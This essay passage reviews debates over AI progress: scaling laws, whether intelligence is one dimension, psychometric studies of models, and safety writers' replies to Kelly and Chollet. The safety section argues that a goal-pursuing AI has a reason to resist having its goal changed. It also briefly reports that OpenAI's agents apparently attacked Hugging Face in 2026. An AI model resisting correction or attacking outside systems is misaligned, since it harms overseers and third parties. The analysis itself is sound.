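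His equation also leaves out everything except the designer's intelligence. A company that buys more chips can run more copies of the same designer, or run it faster. A chess program always plays by the same rules, whereas an engineer stuck on one design can try a different kind of machine. The equation is enough to refute Good's "unquestionably", but not to predict how fast AI will improve.

### Scaling laws

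Felten had no equivalent of the chess record for general-purpose AI. Language models have since supplied one. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The error in question is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss followed a power law:

L = A · C^(−α)

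Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, A is a constant and α is an exponent that sets how quickly the loss falls. For compute they found α = 0.050. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the implications in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute.

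| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 50% |

With training compute growing fivefold a year, the formula predicts that the loss falls by about 8% a year and halves in almost nine years. A power law therefore turns exponential growth in compute into exponential improvement, but the loss takes 20 times as long to halve as compute takes to double. Better algorithms don't change the exponent. Ord cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but each further improvement still requires multiplying compute by the same factor as before.

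The 2020 law implied that developers with more compute should enlarge their models much faster than their training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how a 2022 analysis, known as Chinchilla after the model that came with it, revised this part of the law. The analysis found that the large models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3, had trained on too little data for their size. The Chinchilla curve also flattens more than a power law would, which Ord counts as even worse scaling. Part of the reason is presumably that human writing is never fully predictable, so no amount of compute can bring the loss to zero.

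Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla recipe exactly. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes later work which found that a smaller model trained for longer can be the better choice when many people will use it, because it costs less to run.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though it is an observed regularity that could break down at larger scales. This reliability made scaling laws valuable to developers, who can use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one will perform. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that diminishing returns appear in practice as a growing operational burden, which depends on how efficiently the hardware delivers the compute.

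Loss is a technical measure, and benchmark scores don't have to follow it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 evaluations of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each level of training compute, it estimates the score the best models reach after the further training developers give them before release. These scores form an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points in the middle of the curve and fewer near the top.

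The researchers drew each curve so that about 98% of models would score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models held up well for newer ones, with the share of newer models at or below the curve staying within two percentage points of 98%. Mathematics was the clearest exception. The best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, evidently because training methods improved, so the return on compute isn't fixed even over a few years.

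### Intelligence as a logarithm

Some of the people spending the most on AI agree with the sceptics that doubling the inputs does not double intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." If so, exponential growth in resources produces linear growth in intelligence. OpenAI had published a chart with that pattern a few months earlier, when it introduced o1. The model's accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the compute used, both in training and in answering.

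Altman nevertheless reached the opposite conclusion to Kelly. He claimed that the value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. There is little evidence for his claim about value, and he runs a company that depends on such investment.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord (2026) discuss two OpenAI charts showing compute and revenue both tripling each year. If compute were causing the revenue growth, revenue would be rising in direct proportion to compute, with an exponent of about 1, compared with 0.05 for the loss. Ord thought it more likely that OpenAI's revenue was determining how much compute it could afford. OpenAI also discontinued GPT-4.5, although the model's technical gains were in line with the scaling laws, which suggests that a predictable improvement in a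 model isn't always worth its price.

A rough estimate from 2026 converts the logarithm of effective compute into IQ points. On some modern IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a particular question correctly follows an S-curve, typically rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On AI benchmarks, the same rise typically takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to very roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

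On that estimate, Moore's law alone would add only 7 or 8 IQ points a year. Effective compute has been growing at least tenfold a year, which would add about 50. Going from an AI with an IQ of 100 to one with an IQ of 1,000 would still take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute. An IQ of 1,000 may not mean anything, since good statistical data on human IQ run out at around 145.

Critics of the estimate object that benchmark design produces the shape of the curve. Designers don't release tests that models already pass, and they include hard questions so that the test will last. On any test with a maximum score, gains also have to shrink near the top. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving.

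The reply is that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and would be lopsided on an ordinary axis. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic axis, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50 points. Test designers also influence how much compute it takes to get from the bottom of the test to the top by choosing how widely the questions range in difficulty.

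Actual IQ tests give a lower number. TrackingAI, which gives these tests to AI models, recorded a rise in scores from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026 on questions kept offline. That is 15 to 20 points a year, and at most 20 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Uneven abilities may explain some of the gap, since a model that stays weak on a few kinds of question gains slowly overall.

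### How small gains add up

The sceptics are right that returns to compute diminish, at least as measured by chess ratings and loss. But a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to the 2020 formula, each of those increases lowers the loss by only 19%, yet each new model was plainly more capable than the one before.

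Long tasks show how this can happen. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it would look small on a test of single steps.

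To test this in practice, the researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best ordinary model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so the formula's assumption of a constant p fails.

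Reasoning before answering removed that effect. When models had to handle many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100.

Diminishing returns remain even with compounding. To double the length of the tasks it can complete, a model still has to halve its error rate per step. If that rate fell as slowly as the loss in the 2020 formula, each doubling of task length would take a million times the compute. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while at recent growth rates training compute increases only about 2.5-fold in seven months. So errors on METR's tasks must have been falling far faster than the loss.

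Better algorithms and training aimed at such tasks explain some of this, and the unpredictability of text may explain more. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.8 comes from text nobody could have predicted. Cutting the total by 5%, to 1.9, removes half the avoidable loss.

Thresholds can magnify small gains too. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* gives a simple model in which an AI that makes more errors than people adds nothing, because people keep doing the work. Once its error rate drops below theirs, its value climbs steeply, then levels off because few errors are left to remove. Felten used this model to argue against explosive growth, since the gains from any one task soon run out. But an AI that improves at a steady rate can cross the thresholds for many tasks in quick succession if they lie close together.

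Crossing some of those thresholds may be very valuable. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reply to Ord, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. In that case, the thousandfold increase in cost might be worth paying, even if it added little to a benchmark score.

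## The case that machine minds differ in kind from human ones

Forecasters who expect AI to double and sceptics who expect it to advance in equal steps both assume that minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. Kevin Kelly rejected that assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, three years after his essay on inputs. He argued that machines will think so differently from people that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. If he is right, intelligence is not a single quantity that could be plotted on a growth curve of any shape.

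### Kelly's five counterclaims

Audiences at Kelly's talks most often asked him whether computers would become so much smarter than people that they would take everyone's jobs and drive humanity extinct. He thought this fear rested on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for, and he answered each with a counterclaim.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
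| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thought in another material |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires |

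Kelly used animals to support his claim about dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Machines already have a similar mix of abilities, and Kelly expected engineers to add ways of thinking found nowhere in nature, just as early aircraft designers were inspired by flapping wings but built machines with fixed wings and propellers. He suggested thinking of AI as "alien intelligence", valuable mainly because it differs from ours.

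Kelly argued that human thinking is specialised too, because it evolved for survival on this planet. He held that no design can be the best at everything, so a machine that does many things will do each of them worse than a specialist. He forecast hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them general-purpose. That forecast has held up poorly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that by 2023 researchers had shown that a single model, GPT-4, could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. The trade-off Kelly described may hold between a general system and a specialist built with the same resources. But a general system could still beat people, who face the same trade-off with a brain of fixed size.

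Kelly pointed out that a sufficiently capable computer can carry out any computation, including whatever a brain does, only if it has unlimited memory and time. In practice, a process that runs quickly in one material may run far too slowly in another. He concluded that only something close to brain tissue would think much like a person in real time. But he saw less point in building such a thing the closer it came to real tissue, since people can already produce human minds by having children.

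This argument depends on the cost of computing, so it weakens as computing gets cheaper. Kelly also moved too quickly from a difference in speed to a difference in kind, because a simulated brain that needed ten days to think one day's thoughts would still be a human mind.

The two remaining counterclaims have less to do with differences between minds. Kelly knew of no physical quantity that is infinite, so he doubted that intelligence could be, and he asked why human intelligence couldn't already be near the limit. He also thought enthusiasts overrate thinking, because physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the processes inside the cells.

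Kelly repeated that only the inputs were doubling, but this time he had unlikely support from Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had written to him that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. That is close to the sceptics' view of inputs and outputs. Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 because he thought few levels remained before machines matched the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

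Kelly closed by admitting that he could be wrong. He wrote that researchers might still discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of singularity was low but greater than zero.

### The space of possible minds

Kelly's idea that there are many kinds of mind goes back at least to 1984, when the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted researchers to stop sorting the world into things with minds and things without. He thought the space of possible minds had many gaps, rather than being a smooth continuum or having a single divide. He proposed surveying what different minds can do, then explaining their abilities by the kinds of software-like process that produce them.

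Later writers took up the phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a map on which a tiny circle holds all humans, a larger but still tiny circle around it holds all biological life, and the rest is left for other minds.

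Engineers train language models on what people have written, so they don't pick a spot on such a map at random. The map makes human-like machines look very unlikely only if the choice is random. The size of the space is also weak evidence of how different its members are. Yampolskiy proves that the space is infinite by imagining a mind with a favourite number. Copying the mind and adding one to the number gives a second mind, and repeating this gives infinitely many minds that hardly differ.

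Yampolskiy also counts some human minds as machine minds. If the mind is purely physical, software could accurately simulate a person, and the simulation would be a computer program like any other AI. A working brain emulation, or upload, would therefore be an engineered mind of the same kind as ours. Nobody has built one. But if one is possible, being a machine does not by itself make a mind alien, and the case that machine minds differ in kind has to rest on how engineers build AI.

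### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one scale. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, ranks below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly level with them, and superintelligence above them. The linear model doesn't say how quickly AI will climb, but forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence depend on it, because if minds can't be ordered on a scale, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence.

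Chilson and Schwitzgebel give several reasons against using "human level" as a mark on the scale of intelligence. People keep moving it. When machines mastered chess, for example, chess stopped counting as a peak of intellect. "Human level" also favours whatever humans do well. Children learn language easily, but adults have very small working memories, read slowly and forget much of what they learn. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

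People who hold this view mainly object that general intelligence may not be one thing. Someone could list every type of mental task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose an equally reasonable list with different weights and get a very different number, and no fact would settle which of them was right.

They propose instead defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general if it can handle a broader range of goals and environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to count or weigh them, this capacity varies along an enormous number of dimensions. They call intelligence that works like ours "familiar" and AI's intelligence "strange". AI combines superhuman skill at some tasks with poor performance at others, and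 makes surprising mistakes even in its strong areas. AI researchers call this uneven profile jaggedness.

If a system's intelligence is strange, one absurd error does not show that it lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel an image with changes too slight for people to see. Critics such as Gary Marcus have taken these errors as evidence that the programs have only a superficial grasp of what they recognise. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They argue that a program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people have optical illusions.

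By the same reasoning, a machine's success on one kind of test is weak evidence of broader ability, even though IQ scores may go along with broader abilities in people. The rise in AI scores on TrackingAI's IQ questions shows progress on that type of puzzle. Researchers have to test a system on many kinds of task to learn how broadly it has improved.

The argument is convincing about what single tests can prove, but less so as a forecast. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. Different architectures make different abilities likely, but they don't guarantee that people will be better at any particular thing. Chess programs work very differently from grandmasters, yet there is no part of the game in which grandmasters are still stronger overall.

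### Ranking systems on five abilities

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog Freedom to Tinker, had answered Kelly similarly. It argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his counterclaims were true, because a machine only has to outperform people, not resemble them. Playing center field in baseball also takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is plainly better than the post's author because each is better at all of those skills.

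This reply does not require a common unit. The Czech scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined a space with a separate axis for every ability. Some axes would have a numerical scale, and others would only rank ability from weaker to stronger. The baseball argument needs only the ranking. This table uses made-up scores to compare system A with two rivals and show where the argument stops working.

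| Ability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Writing | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Planning | 55 | 65 | 30 |
| Making sense of a cluttered scene | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| Average | 55 | 70 | 65 |

B beats A on all five abilities, so it ranks higher whatever weights anyone gives mathematics, writing and the other three. B would still rank higher if a new mathematics test gave A and B scores of 5 and 95, or of 50 and 51.

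C is better than A at three abilities and worse at two. With equal weights, C leads 65 to 55. If planning counts for half the total and the other four abilities for an eighth each, A leads 55 to about 52. A takes the lead when planning reaches 43% of the weight. A software company and a removals firm could reasonably disagree about which system is smarter, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

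Even B's clear win over A establishes only a ranking. B's average is 27% higher, but a harder or easier mathematics test would change that percentage. One system can be more intelligent than another in this sense without being any particular number of times more intelligent, so a series of clear wins doesn't establish a doubling time.

If abilities were unrelated, one system would rarely beat another at all of them. The chance that one of two systems leads at all five abilities would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. For ten abilities, it would be 1 in 512. How often one system is clearly smarter than another therefore depends on how strongly abilities are correlated.

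### Whether abilities go together

In people, different mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, to a degree. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defends intelligence as an ordinary, fuzzy concept like strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother at lifting, boxing and gripping, so nobody needs a theory of strength to call him stronger. There may be no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but strength is still a useful word because its components tend to be correlated. The strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72.

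A correlation of 0.72 leaves plenty of exceptions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student with the higher math score in a random pair also has the higher verbal score about 76% of the time. Alexander notes that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test while he was the best chess player in the world. That score is high, but professors at a local university may well score higher.

Alexander's best evidence is the history of AI. For years, prominent researchers dismissed general intelligence as an illusion and expected progress to come from expert knowledge of each field, such as linguistics for language. OpenAI trained very large networks on very large amounts of data, and the networks improved at many things at once. That result counts heavily against Kelly's forecast of separate, narrow minds.

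Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in benchmark scores, using factor analysis or a similar method to measure how much of the variation between models a single number per model can account for. Psychologists call the equivalent number for people *g*, or general intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75%. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, found the highest percentage, using the smallest sample.

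| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Typical test batteries for people | | | 40 to 60% |

AI models look more one-dimensional than people do on these tests, but much of the effect may come from the choice of models. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, Krakauer warns that including both early models, which are bad at everything, and late ones, which are good at everything, raises the correlations between test scores. The correlations may also be higher because models learn from overlapping texts and developers tune them for well-known benchmarks.

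*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also interprets part of its result as overlap between the benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds links between particular tests that this factor doesn't explain. Once it accounts for the general factor, models that do better on a test of common sense tend to do worse on a test that checks for popular misconceptions. It also cites an earlier study that needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

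To reduce the effect of age, Krakauer compared models within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onward. He links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which outperformed other models on problems that reward a long search but not on those that reward broad knowledge. This would support Kelly's view, but the last period contains only four models. With so few models, the main factor would explain around 60% of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so far more data is needed to confirm the apparent split.

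The general factor does establish that models from different generations usually have a clear order. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 across the board. The order of rivals released in the same month is more likely to depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Such factors cannot place people on the same scale, because the samples contain only models and the benchmarks cover only part of what people can do.

### Whether networks come to see the world alike

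If AI systems grow more like each other and more like brains as they improve, Kelly's image of a widening range of alien minds would be wrong. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar convergence inside neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. A network turns each input, such as a photograph of a cat, into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis is that representations become more similar as networks grow, even between image networks and text networks. The suggested reason is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

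*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share that model of reality, then whatever pushes networks toward it, such as greater size or competence, should also make them match recorded brain activity more closely. Such a match would make advanced AI's internal representations more familiar, but it would not show whether a network uses them as a brain does.

Critics question how much convergence there is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports a technical objection that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the number of possible correlations grows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that more capable networks do converge on how things relate to one another, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but that the convergence weakens when the distances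 between things must also match.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a common measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, trained models scored 0.612 with one another, lower than the 0.864 for untrained models. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from design and input alone. A high score therefore can't show by itself that two models have learned the same things about the world.

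The trained models agreed most while processing their input, before producing an answer, and they agreed more on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The same study compares this with mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but control planning and movement very differently. If the comparison holds, AI systems could come to perceive much as we do and still make decisions in unfamiliar ways. Current networks also learn largely from human text and photographs, so their agreement is poor evidence about what a network trained on other data would learn.

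### Going beyond the human range

We might still learn something about minds better than any human one from correlations among human abilities. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies this, though he defends *g* as a measure of differences between people. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his exchange with Pinker on the question, which grew out of a debate about models such as GPT-3.

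Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating it. Computers have easily handled some parts of IQ tests, such as repeating strings of digits, since the 1970s, but that superhuman ability did nothing to help them drive or cure cancer. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Engineers use different technologies to build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, and a single property called "superpower" doesn't explain either.

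Aaronson replied that people could recognise a superintelligence if they met one, for example a system as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as he was beyond an average person in insight. Whether such a system can exist is then a question about physics and engineering. He saw no reason why human intelligence should be near the limit, which also answers Kelly's doubt. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy supply all restricted the human brain, and evolution did not select it for advanced mathematics.

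Pinker also warned that surpassing people at "everything" would mean solving a great many problems, any of which can be very hard, such as driving. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same of a general-purpose computer, a single device for playing music, managing money and simulating physics. The sceptic would have given its designers sound practical advice for a century of work, but would have been wrong to call the idea incoherent.

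Pinker is right that *g*, a statistical factor found in people, does not justify extrapolating beyond the human range. A forecast that AI will reach an IQ of 1,000 by some date makes this mistake. But Aaronson's main question is what happens when machines can do everything important that people do, much better, and that does not depend on *g*. Machines could reach that point through a single general ability or through many separate improvements, and neither route would require them to think like people.

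Difference in kind therefore weakens the case for any single curve of machine intelligence, but it doesn't stop machines from outperforming people. Princeton CITP expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they become smarter. A forecaster can still plot progress on particular kinds of work and estimate when machines will do each better than people. Some human advantages may last indefinitely, and Astral Codex Ten points out that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either. But the human advantages will matter only if they lie in work that people need done.

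## How AI safety writers have replied

Kevin Kelly thought AI was advancing slowly enough to give people decades to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other AI safety writers disagreed with him and with later sceptics who expected bottlenecks or rising difficulty to hold AI back. The dispute is partly about how fast AI will improve and partly about whether smooth improvement would make it any safer.

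### Kelly's case for decades of safety

In his 2014 essay, Kelly moved from a claim about growth to a claim about safety in five steps:

1. AI improves steadily, not exponentially.
2. People therefore have decades in which to adapt to it.
3. The whole world is watching what AI systems do, so people will notice bad decisions.
4. Engineers will then change the algorithms, as they would fix any other fault.
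5. AI will not lock them out. Engineers are unlikely to build a system that nobody can alter, and a system is unlikely to make itself unalterable.

Only the move from the first step to the second uses a growth rate, and the shape of the curve isn't enough to justify it. Suppose AI now stands at 50 on some scale and becomes dangerous at 100. Linear growth of 25 points a year would get it there in two years, while exponential growth that doubles its score every 20 years would take 20. To promise that the danger was decades away, Kelly had to know how fast AI was improving and how far it had to go, and he had no measure of either.

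The last three steps depend on how AI systems behave and how people manage them. They could fail even if progress were slow, for example if a system hid its faults or if its first serious mistake did permanent damage. Kelly defended the fifth step by saying that he saw no advantage for an AI in being impossible to change. But a system that pursues a goal is less likely to achieve it if someone replaces that goal, so the system has at least one reason to resist being changed.

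Kelly wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. In July 2026, however, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Developers may therefore be able to correct a system only after it has done harm.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

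Kelly had argued earlier that progress would take time even if a superintelligence appeared tomorrow. In *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008, he imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He asked what would happen the next day, and answered, "not much." He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody can work out how cells age from the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take months or years. Researchers can speed up a simulation, but they still have to check it against the real thing.

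*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, considers how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than they do now. On evidence, it argues that people often have what they need long before they have the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. It also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels.

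The balloon is the better example. People who recognise Napoleon in 42 pixels are picking him out from faces they already know, which is a different task from learning how an unfamiliar disease works.

On the second question, *Think Twice* suggests running experiments faster, making each one more informative, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. A better mind might need ten experiments where a worse one needs a thousand. During the Second World War, radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years, a pace that *Think Twice* guesses was three to four times faster than normal. An AI could copy itself to get more researchers, and the copies would never tire.

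Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, with six years spent thinking and four spent waiting for the results of eight rounds of experiments. An AI that thinks instantly would finish in four years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only two rounds, it would finish in one. But the second round couldn't begin until the first was over, however many experiments ran in parallel. If doctors had to follow the patients for five years, the project would take at least five years.

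Kelly was therefore right that some of the waiting would remain, but wrong if he meant that nature fixes the pace of research. The history of protein folding supports both points. Kelly had dismissed a scenario in which an AI solves that problem within hours and orders new proteins by mail. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion between two AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky noted that the program AlphaFold 2 was already good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. But AlphaFold 2 had learned from shapes that experimenters spent decades measuring. Yudkowsky also observed that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay.

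Kelly had never denied that AI would speed up science, and *Think Twice* did not estimate how much waiting its methods would remove, so the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He attacked I. J. Good's idea of a runaway loop of machines designing better machines, which Felten also questioned.

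Chollet thought intelligence made sense only in relation to a particular body, culture and set of problems. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He also noted that people with extremely high IQs don't gain extreme power. He expected civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and billions of brains, to create superhuman AI, and saw no reason why one AI should then be able to do the same alone.

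Chollet claimed that self-improving systems make linear progress. Civilisation has long used its tools to make better tools, but physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950. He denied that any complex real-world system keeps growing exponentially, because as one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving, but he still expects bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion.

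Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. He said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

He answered the theorem with a coin that may be biased. One simple way to predict the next toss, known as Laplace's rule, is to estimate the chance of heads as

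(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 67%. A rival rule that always says 73% does well only if the coin has roughly that bias, while Laplace's rule can learn any bias. A person does better still if heads and tails alternate, since Laplace's rule would stay near 50%. In a world of pure chance none of these methods would beat guessing, and the theorem counts such worlds equally with ours. But our world has patterns, so some methods can be far more general than others. That disposes of the theorem as an objection to superhuman AI.

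Yudkowsky answered the point about civilisation with AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It started with no record of human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. This refutes Chollet's general rule, because a single system outdid the accumulated work of many people. Chollet therefore needed a special reason why this could never happen in AI design. One possible reason is that Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games cheaply, whereas testing a new AI design may take an expensive training run.

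In the debate over linear progress, Chollet claimed that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the world economy, which has grown exponentially even though every part of it could have become a bottleneck. The example refutes Chollet's claim, but it gives little support to the idea of an explosion, because world output doubles only about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

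Chollet considered science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him that recent scientific progress had been linear. Yudkowsky blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He offered no evidence for that explanation, and an obvious alternative is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Astral Codex Ten mentions research that suggests this, which found that the rate of discovery stayed constant while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

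Yudkowsky's best answer on bottlenecks was a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster but have to use ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times. Bottlenecks would then have removed 95% of the gain, but a year's work would still take about a week. The speed of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on that guess.

### Naam's model of rising difficulty

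Ramez Naam, who has more recently criticized benchmark charts, earlier tried to quantify diminishing returns. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes two of his posts. Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, or even exponentially. If it rises with the square, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

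The 70% appears to come from a square root. Doing twice the work produces a mind √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2. But in Naam's example, the team, at intelligence 1, has already built an AI at 2. By the same rule, that AI should be able to build one at 2 × √2, or 2.8, which is more intelligent than itself. Gwern made a simpler objection, that the AI could get 100% by copying itself.

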